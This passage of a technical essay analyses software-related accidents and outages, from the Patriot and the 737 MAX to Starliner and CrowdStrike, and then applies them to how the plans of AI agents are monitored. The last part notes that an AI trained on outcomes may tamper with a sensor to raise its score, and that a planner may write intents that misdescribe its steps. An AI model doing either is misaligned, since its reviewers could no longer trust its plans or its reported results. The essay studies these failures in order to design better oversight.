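| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the radar would look in the wrong place. The battery had been running for more than 100.

Although the arithmetic looks like a coding fault, the Patriot's designers hadn't planned for the way the Army used it. They built it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and to stay in one place for only a few hours so that the enemy wouldn't find it. In the Gulf, the Army left batteries running in fixed positions against missiles that flew more than twice as fast. The shift is proportional to both the running time and the target's speed, so both changes increased it.

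Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, identifies two mistakes: the imprecise conversion, and the program's use of the time since start-up when the time since the current radar scan began would have been enough. The engineer Martyn Thomas had raised the second. Correcting either would have prevented the error, so Ladkin concludes that causal analysis alone can't show which mattered more.

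He also notes that the official account doesn't state whether the requirements limited running time. If they did, the software may have met its specification, and the Army violated one of its assumptions by running it too long. If they set no limit, the program didn't do what was required. Without the requirements document, neither side can fairly cite the Patriot failure as evidence for its view.

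The Army also had a chance to prevent the loss. On 11 February, its Patriot office received Israeli data showing a noticeable shift after eight hours. It released corrected software five days later, then warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the loss.

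A similar failure occurred in 2004 at an air traffic control centre in California, according to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). A countdown timer reached zero and shut down the system that controllers used to talk to pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration knew about the bug and had ordered a restart every 30 days until a patch arrived, but staff hadn't done it. The backup also failed, and aircraft came too close to each other at least five times.

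### The Toyota dispute

Investigators don't always agree that software was involved. In 2011, the US Department of Transportation announced the results of an inquiry into unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. NASA, which had examined the electronics, "found no evidence" that a malfunction there had caused large unintended accelerations. The inquiry did confirm two mechanical causes, sticking accelerator pedals and pedals that became trapped.

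Two years later, an American jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. There were several hundred similar lawsuits, but Yoshida (2013) reports in *Toyota Case* that this was the first in which a jury heard extensive testimony from embedded software experts. Two of them, Michael Barr and Philip Koopman, described serious weaknesses in the car's software.

- Toyota had said that the program used 41% of its stack, an area of memory for temporary data. Barr put the figure at 94%, as EDN's *Toyotas killer firmware* reports. A program that overfills its stack can overwrite other data.
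- Toyota stored second copies of many important values so that the software could detect corruption, but it had no second copy of the target throttle angle.
- One part of the program, which Barr called "Task X", controlled both the throttle and the cruise control. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota, says that the experts also described task failures that would disable the car's fail-safes.

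The jury found against Toyota, and the parties settled before it could decide on punitive damages.

The verdict is consistent with NASA's finding. Investigators can fail to find a malfunction even though one is possible, and experts can prove that code is weak without proving that it caused a particular crash. The physical evidence in the case was 150 feet of skid marks, which Koopman (2014) takes to imply that the throttle was open while the driver was braking. But a trapped pedal would also hold the throttle open. A civil jury only has to decide which explanation is more likely.

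The case therefore isn't a confirmed accident from coding faults. It does show that poor code can make a malfunction hard to rule out, because the experts found thousands of global variables, values that any part of the program can change. Defenders of the finding could reasonably add that Toyota's engineers made some of these mistakes before they wrote any code, for example when they decided which values to copy. But these were mistakes in design, not in requirements.

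### Holzmann's rules for code

Gerard Holzmann, a computer scientist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argued in 2006 for stricter discipline in the code itself. His article "The Power of 10" proposes ten rules for safety-critical programs. He kept the list short because programmers tend to ignore long ones, and made the rules strict and simple so that software tools can check them automatically.

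One rule bans recursion, in which a routine calls itself. Without recursion, a tool can calculate the maximum stack space a program will need. EDN reports that Barr found recursion in Toyota's code, which would have made the disputed stack figure harder to establish. Another requires a fixed upper limit on every loop, so that the program can't get stuck in one.

Defenders of the finding can object that no rule about code would have told Ariane 5's programmers how fast the new rocket would fly. But Holzmann also asks for frequent assertions, which can catch some false domain assumptions while the program is running. An assertion states something that should be true at that point in the program and what to do if it isn't. In the Therac-25, an assertion that the turntable matched the beam settings could have kept the beam off at Tyler.

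Somebody still has to think of the right assertion and choose a safer response than Ariane 5's shutdown.

### How thin the evidence is

The National Research Council's committee found a "pervasive lack of evidence" about how often software fails, how serious the failures are, and which development methods work.

The committee gives several reasons. Running a program rarely changes it, so a software failure seldom leaves physical evidence like the fractured part of a broken wing. Investigators therefore need the design documents and a record of what the program did, and often only the manufacturer has the expertise to interpret them. Manufacturers may have reasons not to publish the results. The large collections of software failures come mostly from press reports, and most published analyses are by academics who worked from secondary sources.

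Many failures never reach an official record. The committee cites a 1986 government study of more than 1,000 medical device failures, which found that only 1% had been reported to the FDA. Counts based on the FDA's records could therefore be unrepresentative in ways nobody can measure.

Yet the same committee states that requirements errors are "by far the largest class of problems". It says software engineers know this well, but cites no study. For the related claim that bugs cause only a tiny proportion of failures, it cites a figure of 3% from a study of fatal accidents in a 2001 book by Donald MacKenzie. MacKenzie's earlier survey of computer-related deaths had no separate category for requirements, so a small share of deaths from software error in that survey would not imply a large share from requirements errors.

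The committee makes an exception for security, where it says the overwhelming majority of reported vulnerabilities are in the code. A coding fault that would almost never cause an accident by chance can still be dangerous if an attacker searches for it and triggers it.

Defenders of the finding can rightly reply that limited evidence still counts, and that the spacecraft studies had access to internal records most researchers never see. But this supports a claim about spacecraft more than one about software in general, so the objection still applies to any single percentage given for all software-related accidents.

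### What testing leaves behind

Even perfect accident records would give a misleading picture of where developers make mistakes, because testing catches some kinds of mistakes better than others. Tests based on the specification expose many coding faults but few missing requirements.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a project starts with 100 coding faults and 20 requirements flaws, and testing removes 95% of the coding faults and 20% of the requirements flaws.

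| | Before testing | After testing |
|---|---|---|
| Coding faults | 100 | 5 |
| Requirements flaws | 20 | 16 |
| Requirements share | 17% | 76% |

The developers made five times as many coding faults as requirements flaws, but requirements flaws make up three-quarters of those left after checking. Someone who saw only the second column could miss the value of checking code. If the project stopped checking for coding faults, all 100 would remain alongside the 16 requirements flaws. The requirements share would fall to 14%, but the total would rise from 21 to 116.

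The result also depends heavily on what share of the coding faults testing removes. If it removed only 80%, 20 would remain and the requirements share would be 44%.

This is only an illustration, and it treats every fault as equally dangerous. But the mechanism probably affected Lutz's figures too, because her records left out module testing. It could explain the difference she found between safety-related and other errors only if programmers had tested the dangerous parts of the code more thoroughly, which they may have done.

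Defenders can also use the illustration to support their advice. Halving the remaining coding faults would reduce the total from 21 to 18.5, while halving the remaining requirements flaws would reduce it to 13. If both take the same effort, any extra effort should go into requirements. That is a good reason to do requirements work in addition to code checking, but not instead of it.

Nobody knows the real removal rates, and they may be lower than 95% even for critical software. The National Research Council describes a 2001 study by Andy German and Gavin Mooney, who examined aircraft software that had passed certification at the two strictest levels. They found many serious, safety-related defects, and software certified at the strictest level had no fewer than software certified at the level below.

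Software also keeps changing after its first tests. Between 1992 and 1998, the FDA attributed 242 medical device recalls to software, and in 192 of them (79%) developers had introduced the defect while maintaining a program already in use.

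## Aircraft, spacecraft and computer outages since 2018

Late changes also contributed to three well-known failures since 2018. Boeing gave a flight-control function on the 737 MAX more power over the aircraft, the Japanese company ispace chose a new landing site on the Moon, and the security company CrowdStrike sent new data to software already running on millions of computers. In a fourth failure, the software on Boeing's Starliner capsule lacked a condition the engineers knew about. The 737 MAX and the lunar lander support the claim that dangerous software usually does what its designers asked for. Starliner and CrowdStrike count against it, although both failures involved an interface.

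### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added this function because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled with the nose high. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, if a sensor reported too large an angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

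The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS flight-control software used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. Prokop (2023), in *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, notes that the design did not account for a false reading and that pilots had no training in responding to one.

Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their 2019 final report that relying on a single sensor had met all the certification requirements. They also found that Boeing had wrongly assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted nose-down movement. In the notation of the world and the machine, the program satisfied its specification (S), but this didn't make the aircraft safe because an assumption about pilots (part of W) was false.

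A design change also weakened the safety assessment. Originally, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in tight manoeuvres at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. The engineers who had to judge how dangerous a malfunction could be therefore assumed that MCAS could move the stabiliser only about a quarter as far as it actually could.

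The 2.5-degree limit applied only to a single activation. If a pilot corrected the movement and the sensor still read high, MCAS could act again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, it activated more than 20 times.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots reacted to the unwanted stabiliser movement, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, the false sensor reading also set off several other warnings, so the pilots faced a harder problem than those in the tests.

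Hindsight is a weaker objection here than in many other cases, because engineers know that external aircraft sensors can fail, and documents from the time show which assumptions Boeing made. A competent programmer who followed the design would have written software that behaved the same way. The accidents also fit Lutz's account of how such errors arise, since information about one part of the system didn't reach everyone who needed it.

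### ispace's 2023 lunar landing

The 737 MAX software accepted a false reading. Software on ispace's lunar lander, Hakuto-R, rejected a true one.

In April 2023, the lander was approaching the Moon's surface when it crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres. The sensor correctly measured a sharp rise in altitude. But the software was designed to treat the sensor as faulty if a measurement differed too much from its own running estimate, so it ignored the sensor and relied on the estimate from then on.

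When the lander's estimated altitude reached zero, it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell. In lunar gravity of about 1.6 m/s², an object dropped from 5 kilometres hits the ground at roughly 127 metres per second.

ispace explained in its May 2023 report that the rule was meant to protect the lander from a broken altitude sensor. Lutz recommended this kind of defensive design. A reviewer using her checklist would have found a defined response to an implausible altitude, but the designers had misjudged what counted as implausible.

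The company traced this mistake to its decision to change the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, when engineers approved the detailed design. Its many landing simulations didn't adequately represent the terrain along the new route. As with Ariane 5, engineers had tested the software against conditions that no longer applied.

The loss therefore supports the claim about requirements. A more realistic simulation could have exposed the flaw even if no one had thought of the missing requirement, because the simulated lander would have crossed the same cliff. ispace lost another lander in June 2025 but attributed that loss to a hardware problem with the laser that measured altitude.

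### Starliner's clock

Boeing's Starliner capsule, built to take astronauts to the International Space Station, made its first orbital flight, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. The capsule was meant to set its mission timer from its Atlas V rocket's clock late in the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct launch time. It read the clock hours too early, so its timer was wrong by about 11 hours.

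The effect appeared about half an hour after liftoff. The capsule had separated from the rocket and needed to fire its engines to reach a stable orbit. According to its timer, the moment for this burn had passed long before, so the software skipped it. Ground controllers had trouble getting commands through by radio, and by the time the capsule reached a stable orbit, it had used too much fuel to dock with the station.

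John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, said the software was supposed to read the rocket's clock only in the final phase of the countdown. The program lacked that condition, as The Space Review's *Starliner software setback* reports. NASA called the fault a coding error.

By these accounts, the engineers knew the requirement but the program didn't implement it. That makes it a coding fault at an interface, more like Mars Climate Orbiter than Ariane 5. The public accounts don't show whether the document the programmers worked from included the condition. If it didn't, the case would resemble Mars Polar Lander, whose software requirements omitted something other engineers on the project knew.

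#### Testing in pieces

Boeing tested Starliner's software for different phases of the mission separately. According to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, it never ran the whole software suite from beginning to end because a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* reports that Boeing considered the separate tests "adequate and comprehensive" at the time.

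To test the launch phase, Boeing sent Starliner's flight computers to the rocket's manufacturer, United Launch Alliance, in Denver, where engineers ran them with the rocket's systems, according to Aerospace America. The simulation stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket. The wrong time was harmless until then because the capsule used it to start a burn only after separation. Boeing tested the next phase separately, presumably with a correct clock, since the test showed no problem.

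Mulholland said that running the joint test "for a number of minutes longer" would have revealed the fault. His claim is easier to believe than most claims made in hindsight, because the capsule would have visibly failed to fire its engines. But if the simulated countdown started after the rocket had set the correct time, the capsule would have read the right value and passed the longer test.

The clock fault prompted engineers to check the rest of the software while Starliner was in orbit, and they found a second fault. Before re-entry, the capsule's crew module separates from its service module, which carries the main thrusters. The service module then needs a different list of which valve controls which thruster to steer itself away. The software was set to use the joined spacecraft's list even after separation. The two modules could have collided, possibly damaging the heat shield, but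 the engineers corrected the list in time.

A longer test might not have revealed this fault, because the emulator that Boeing used in place of the real thruster controller also had the wrong list. The real controller was in New Mexico for engine firings when Boeing tested this part of the software.

| Fault | Why the tests missed it | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission timer | The joint test with the rocket stopped at separation | Continuing the test to the first engine burn |
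| Thruster list | The emulator contained the same mistake | The real controller, or an accurate emulator |

#### What the review recommended

NASA and Boeing set up an independent team to review the flight. The team kept its full list of recommendations confidential because it contained proprietary information, so the public record doesn't show exactly what the team thought a full run would have caught. The claim about running the test for longer comes from Mulholland. Prokop quotes a NASA statement that testing had failed to identify the faults "despite their detectability".

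The review's public recommendations support the same conclusion. In March 2020, NASA called for better end-to-end testing, with emulators similar enough to the real spacecraft to reveal problems. By July, the review team had made 80 recommendations. *CST-100 Update* (2020), a copy of NASA's announcement, gives the number in each category.

| Category | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Process and operations | 35 |
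| Testing and simulation | 21 |
| Requirements | 10 |
| Software | 7 |
| Knowledge capture and hardware | 7 |

The testing recommendations include an end-to-end run before every flight, with as much real flight hardware as possible. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) confirms that Boeing had not done such a run before the 2019 flight. The number of recommendations for each cause doesn't measure its importance, since one serious cause may need only one recommendation. Nineteen of the 80 recommendations also came from the radio problem, according to SpaceNews.

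One recommendation about requirements was for Boeing to check that its tests covered every software requirement with several logical conditions. The timer requirement was one of these, since the capsule had to read the rocket's clock, but only after the final countdown had begun. A test that checked only whether the capsule read the clock would have passed.

According to SciTechDaily, Boeing and NASA rehearsed the second test flight from 26 hours before launch through docking to landing. The rehearsal started well before the point in the mission where the first capsule had read the wrong time.

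Starliner is the closest engineering parallel to reviewing an AI agent's plan one step at a time. Boeing's test of the launch phase could pass because the capsule separated properly, and its test of the next phase could pass because the engines fired when the clock was right. The fault was in a value that one phase passed to the next. To find it, the engineers needed a test that followed the value across that boundary, but they didn't need to examine each phase more closely or run all 25 hours. Even a test of the whole mission, however, would have missed the mistake in the thruster list if the emulator had still contained it.

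Full rehearsals of the software also can't show that the hardware is sound. Starliner had thruster failures on its first crewed flight in 2024. NASA gave that flight its most serious mishap classification in February 2026, as Whitney reported in *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation*. NASA blamed a combination of hardware failures, gaps in equipment testing and organisational problems.

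### CrowdStrike's missing value

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security program Falcon crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Falcon runs deep in the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike published a technical analysis that August. Falcon uses detection rules that the company can update without replacing the program. The part of the program that applies the rules, called the interpreter, compares each field in a rule with a value from the computer.

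1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a kind of rule with 21 fields. The code that passed values to the interpreter supplied only 20.
2. The first rules of this kind accepted anything in field 21, so the interpreter never looked for the missing value. Tests also used rules like this, and they passed.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value in field 21. An automatic validator approved it, because the validator also assumed that the interpreter would receive 21 values.
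4. The interpreter tried to read the twenty-first value in a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

This is a clear interface flaw, since one part of the program provided 20 values and another expected 21. It is also a coding fault, because the definition of the rule stated the correct number of fields but the code that supplied the values didn't match it. The interpreter also didn't check the length of the list before reading from it. Holzmann's advice to use assertions applies here, because a simple check could have rejected the rule and left the computer running.

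The validator approved the new rule because the rule conformed to the definition. The validator could have caught the problem only by checking what the rest of the program would supply, or by running the rule in the real interpreter.

CrowdStrike added checks on the number of fields and the length of the list. It also began to release such updates in stages, so that a bad one would reach a small group of computers first. Staged release can limit the damage even when nobody foresaw the problem, so it is useful against requirements flaws as well as coding faults.

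### Outages and an aircraft recall in 2025

The clearest accounts of software causes in 2025 come from companies' own reports on internet outages. The outages didn't destroy any equipment, and the companies chose what to publish, but the reports are detailed enough to classify the faults.

In October 2025, Amazon Web Services lost access to one of its main databases, and many websites that depended on it stopped working. The company's report describes a race condition between two programs that updated the database's internet addresses. One program checked that its set of addresses was newer than the one in use, and then ran unusually slowly. By the time it installed its set, the other program had installed a newer one, which the slow program overwrote. The other program then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up, which left the database with no address.

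Each program did a sensible job, and the slow program's check was correct when it was made, but the designers relied on the result staying true until the program finished. Whether this counts as a coding fault or a false domain assumption depends on what the design documents said about delays, and Amazon didn't publish them.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage in November 2025. Engineers changed the permissions on a database, and an existing query began to return duplicate entries. The query fed a file that Cloudflare's software used to recognise automated visitors. The file roughly doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit in the program that read it, which crashed. The query's author had relied on the database showing only one copy of each entry, which was true until engineers changed the permissions for an unrelated reason. This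 is a broken domain assumption, but the program's response to an oversized file was also poorly coded.

A JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down in October 2025, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the flight-control computers, and told airlines to modify about 6,000 aircraft. Most only needed to return to an earlier software version. Radiation that changes stored data is a hardware problem, much like the memory fault on the Boeing 717, but the remedy suggests the newer software was less able to handle it. An analyst could therefore classify the cause as hardware, coding or a missing requirement.

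### Prokop's list of incidents

Lorraine Prokop, NASA's Technical Fellow for Software, led a broader effort to find patterns in such events. Two NASA teams searched mission archives, accident reports and other sources for cases since 1962 in which software behaved unexpectedly and caused, or nearly caused, a serious loss. Most cases are from aerospace, with a few from medicine and commercial computing.

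Prokop's August 2023 report covers 47 incidents. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* expanded the list to 55 in September 2023. The latest full version is Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, from March 2024.

The published percentages don't always agree with her tables of incidents. For example, the summary of the August report gives 30% for absence of code, but the table lists it for 17 of the 47 incidents, or 36%. The last two columns below come from counting the entries in the tables.

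| | August 2023, summary | August 2023, 47 incidents | March 2024, 55 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output, rather than none | 87% | 87% (41) | 85% (47) |
| Error located in code or logic | 62% | 62% (29) | 58% (32) |
| Error located in stored data | 13% | 15% (7) | 16% (9) |
| Error located in sensor or command input | 25% | 23% (11) | 25% (14) |
| Absence of code | 30% | 36% (17) | 40% (22) |
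| "Unknown-unknowns" | 20% | 19% (9) | 16% (9) |
| Computer science or poor programming | No such category | No such category | 18% (10) |

The changes come from eight added incidents, among them SOHO and ispace's lander. Prokop marked five of the eight as absence of code and none as unknown-unknowns, which are problems that reasonable effort could not have uncovered beforehand. She didn't reclassify any of the original 47 in the categories that both versions share. The apparent jump from 30% to 40% for absence of code therefore comes mostly from a discrepancy in the first report. The 2024 report has a smaller discrepancy, with 16% for computer science in the summary but 18% in the text and the table.

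#### Code or logic

Prokop's categories describe where an error showed up in the software, and "code or logic" explicitly includes missing requirements. If nobody tells programmers about a danger, the program will have no code to handle it, and her method counts that as an error in the code. So the finding that 58% or 62% of the errors were in "code or logic" doesn't show that Lutz was wrong about requirements.

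Of the 2024 table's 32 incidents in this category, 14 also count as absence of code and 8 as computer science or poor programming. One, an Amazon outage in 2020, counts as both. In the other 11, including Starliner, the code existed and was wrong, but for a reason that Prokop didn't consider a matter of computer science.

Prokop can't confirm Lutz's finding either, because she left root causes for later study. In her slides for a 2024 workshop, she claims that very few of the code and logic errors were "mistakes". That is plausible, but it depends on why programmers wrote the code as they did, which she hadn't investigated.

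She also remarks that in all of these incidents the software arguably performed "exactly as programmed". This is a much weaker claim than Leveson's, that software in accidents usually operates exactly as specified, because any program on working hardware does what its programmers wrote. The Therac-25, for example, performed as programmed when it skipped a safety check on every 256th pass.

Prokop's 18% for computer science covers problems such as race conditions, arithmetic problems and typing errors, so it doesn't measure departures from a correct specification. She includes Ariane 5, whose specification lacked the new rocket's trajectory, but leaves out Starliner, where NASA blamed the coding. She puts Mars Climate Orbiter, whose program violated a written specification, under stored data.

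#### Absence of code

Of the listed shares, the 40% for absence of code is the closest to a figure for missing requirements. Prokop acknowledges that one could equate the two, but she doubts that engineers write requirements in enough detail for that. Her example is a group of F-22 fighters that lost navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line in 2007 and had to follow their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. A requirement could have covered the date line, but Prokop suggests that a realistic test flight might have been a better way to find the problem.

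Prokop asked whether adding code could have averted the problem, which is a very inclusive test. When a SpaceX rocket broke up during launch in 2015, the Dragon capsule on top of it survived, but then hit the ocean because its software had no provision for opening the parachutes in that situation. Prokop counts this as a software incident with absent code, although the software played no part in destroying the rocket. She recognises that any category of this kind is open to the objection that it relies on hindsight.

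Her judgements about unknown-unknowns are the least convincing. She includes the 737 MAX, although a failed sensor is one of the first things a safety analyst should consider. She also includes a Tupolev Tu-204 of the Russian airline Red Wings, which crashed after landing in a crosswind in 2012. Its thrust reversers wouldn't deploy unless both main landing gears were compressed, and one wasn't. When the crew selected full reverse, the engines produced more forward thrust. Five of the eight people on board died. Investigators of the Warsaw accident had described the same weakness in an Airbus 18 years earlier.

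Prokop's list omits the Warsaw accident and Kosmos 419, a 1971 Soviet Mars probe that, according to *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight*, never left Earth orbit because of a mix-up between hours and years. The list contains only what the teams could find and document, so its percentages are not estimates for all aerospace software. It also has no harmless errors, so it can't reproduce Lutz's best evidence, which was the difference between harmful and harmless errors.

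Newer NASA guidance puts incomplete requirements, flawed design logic and coding mistakes together as one item in its list of causes of software hazards (NASA, 2026). That may be enough for engineers who want to prevent a hazard, but anyone who uses the list to count incidents will be unable to separate the three.

#### Wrong output

Prokop's most reliable result is that in 47 of the 55 incidents, the software produced wrong output and kept running. This count depends less on judgement than the others because an observer can usually tell whether a computer has stopped without knowing much about its purpose.

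Engineers often protect against software failures with a watchdog timer, a device that restarts a program that stops responding. A program that keeps running but sends the wrong command won't trigger it. Prokop judged that restarting would have helped in only 4 of the 55 cases. Of those four, only the Patriot battery at Dhahran involved software that was producing wrong output.

She therefore recommends independent monitoring and a backup that differs from the main software. Citing Lutz, she argues that the difference should begin with the requirements and extend to the tests. Two teams given the same incomplete requirements can leave out the same thing even if they use different programming languages.

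## What checking each plan step against its stated intent can catch

Prokop wants the monitor of a critical system to be independent of the software it watches. Some proposals for AI agents make a similar division, so the model that writes a plan doesn't also approve it and carry it out. Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this arrangement an open agency and contrasts it with a single agent that plans and acts by itself.

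In an open agency, people give a goal to several AI models, which propose different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small increments, within a budget and a schedule, while monitors watch the results and prompt revisions. Drexler intends this for large tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Planners must write out their plans because other components need to read them to act, and evaluators can reject a poorly explained plan.

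Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for literature reviews, makes a related proposal for training and supervising AI systems. Its essay *The spectrum* (2022) argues for supervising the process that leads to an answer instead of the outcome. Ought defines process-based systems as ones that divide a task in ways people can understand and whose reasoning steps are supervised directly.

Drexler and Ought both propose fuller checks than comparing each step with its stated intent. Drexler's evaluators compare whole plans. Ought gives programmers as an example of people who trust a process, and says they reason about what each line does and how the lines "go together". A step check includes only the first kind of reasoning, so its weaknesses don't necessarily apply to the fuller proposals.

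### The case for small steps

Some tasks have outcomes that take too long to wait for. A forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades can't be confirmed until those decades have passed, but people can judge the reasoning behind it now if it is split into small enough steps. Ought gives the example of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. They clarify the question, search for studies, and check whether each study addresses the question, whether it was a randomised trial and how likely it is to be biased. Someone who couldn't assess the final answer can often assess the answers to these smaller questions.

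Ought also argues that an AI system trained on outcomes may learn to raise the measure of success without achieving the goal, for example by tampering with a sensor. A reviewer who approves actions in advance doesn't depend on that measure.

Step checks also locate errors early. If a 50-step plan ends badly, the outcome alone doesn't show which step was faulty. A reviewer who finds the fault while checking the plan can correct it before later steps build on it and before the agent does anything irreversible.

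The Titan launch that stranded a Milstar satellite costing about $800 million is probably the best argument for this kind of check. According to Leveson, an engineer should have entered a filter constant as -1.992476 but entered -0.1992476. Anyone who compared the two numbers could have prevented the loss without knowing what the filter did. As the earlier calculation showed, coding faults can look unimportant in the accident record partly because people check for them.

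On the day of the same launch, an engineer noticed low readings for the rocket's roll and ran a program to test the gyroscopes. The program used default constants instead of the ones on the rocket, so it found nothing wrong. The reviewer of an AI agent's plan therefore needs to see the exact command the agent will run, since a summary could describe the right action even if the command is wrong.

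Ought was unsure whether process-based systems could compete. It conceded that developers can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training all of it on final results, and that research on vision and language had already moved towards such training. This training can also make a component's label a poor description of what it does. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has one network that appears to predict the next state of the game. But because its developers trained all its networks together to earn rewards, that network need not represent the game in any way a person would recognise. A planner trained on final results might likewise write intents that describe its steps poorly.

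### Proofs and plans

Checking each step of a mathematical proof separately is enough to verify the whole proof. If every line follows from the premises or from earlier lines, then the conclusion follows from the premises, however long the proof is, because adding a line can't make an earlier one false.

One step in a plan may create a condition that a later step needs, and a step between them may remove it. This can happen even when all three steps do exactly what they were meant to do.

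Leveson lists three assumptions behind any attempt to understand a system by studying its parts separately. The parts must not affect one another through feedback loops, each part must behave the same way alone as in the whole, and the way the parts fit together must be simple enough to consider apart from the parts themselves. Unlike the lines of a proof, the steps of a plan often don't meet all three conditions.

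Checking each step separately is enough when no step can change anything that another step relies on. For example, if an agent has to rename 50 unrelated files and each step touches only its own file, then 50 correct steps make a correct plan. But it is hard to know whether a particular plan meets this condition.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, similarly distinguish closed worlds, where the problem largely comes with its own checker, from open worlds, where no single checker covers everything. They use this distinction to explain why organisations find capable models hard to deploy. They propose turning people's partly stated purposes into documents that others can inspect and that limit what the agent does.

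### Five steps that lose an appointment

Suppose a clinic asks an AI agent to move its appointment records from an old server to a new one without losing any bookings. The agent writes this plan.

| Step | Action | Stated intent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close the booking website | Stop patients from booking online during the copying |
| 2 | Copy all bookings to the new server | Give the new server every current booking |
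| 3 | Reopen the website | Let patients book again as soon as possible |
| 4 | Connect the website to the new server | Store future bookings on the new server |
| 5 | Erase the old server | Remove patient data from a machine the clinic is giving up |

A reviewer who checks the steps one at a time can approve all five, because each achieves its stated intent. But the website is still connected to the old server when it reopens. Any booking made between steps 3 and 4 goes to the old server, and step 5 erases it. The patient later arrives for an appointment that the clinic has no record of.

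The copying and the erasing both worked. Step 5 relied on the new server having every current booking, which was true after step 2 but stopped being true soon after step 3. The agent could have avoided the problem by doing step 4 before step 3.

The reviewer might have noticed the danger by considering steps 3 and 5 together. A plan with n steps has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so this plan has 10 and a 50-step plan has 1,225. At two minutes each, a reviewer could check 50 steps in under two hours but would need about 41 hours to check all the pairs. Some problems also involve three or more steps. For example, whether steps 3 and 5 conflict depends on where step 4 comes.

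In practice, most pairs of steps are unrelated, so a reviewer could skip them. But the reviewer can recognise those pairs only if each step comes with a list of what it needs and what it might change.

### The assume-guarantee rule

A contract provides such a list. Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, describes an assume-guarantee contract as a specification that states what a component expects from its surroundings and what the component itself must do. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for "M guarantees G whenever A holds". The basic rule for combining two components is then:

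⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩, ⟨G⟩ M₂ ⟨H⟩ ⊢ ⟨A⟩ M₁ + M₂ ⟨H⟩

If the first component guarantees what the second assumes, the two together guarantee H whenever A holds. An analyst can show this without studying the inside of both components at once.

*Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), a set of slides from the aerospace company Rockwell Collins, contains a small numerical example of the kind that the company's AGREE tool checks automatically.

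| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | Input below 20 | Output less than twice the input |
| Component B | Input below 20 | Output less than the input plus 15 |
| Component C | Nothing | Output equal to the sum of its two inputs |
| Whole system | Input below 10 | Output below 50 |

Suppose A receives the system's input and sends its output to B and C, and B also sends its output to C. Suppose also that all the values are whole numbers. The system's input is then at most 9, so A's output is at most 17. This satisfies B's assumption, so B's output is at most 31. C adds these two outputs and gets at most 48, so the system meets its guarantee.

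If the values could be fractions, A's output could be almost 20 and B's almost 35, so their sum could be almost 55 even though every component met its contract. The argument depends on the values being whole numbers, which none of the four contracts specifies. A real design would normally declare this elsewhere, as a data type.

The rule needs an addition for plans, because other steps may come between the one that establishes a condition and the one that needs it. A plan delivers its guarantees if three things are true:

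- Each step fulfils its own contract.
- Each step's assumptions follow from the starting conditions or from what earlier steps guarantee.
- No step or outside event makes an assumption false before the step that needs it has finished.

A step check covers only the first of these. The others require contracts like the following for the clinic's plan.

| Step | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Close the website | Nothing | The website accepts no bookings |
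| 2. Copy | No bookings arrive during the copying | The new server has every current booking |
| 3. Reopen the website | The copying has finished | The website accepts bookings |
| 4. Connect the website | The new server is running | The website sends new bookings to the new server |
| 5. Erase | The new server has every current booking | The old server has no patient data |

Step 5 relies on an assumption from step 2, so the reviewer checks whether steps 3 and 4 could make it false. Step 3 lets patients add bookings, which the website sends to the old server until step 4. The assumption may therefore be false when step 5 begins, so the plan fails the check before the agent runs any of it. If steps 3 and 4 are swapped, new bookings go to the new server and the assumption stays true.

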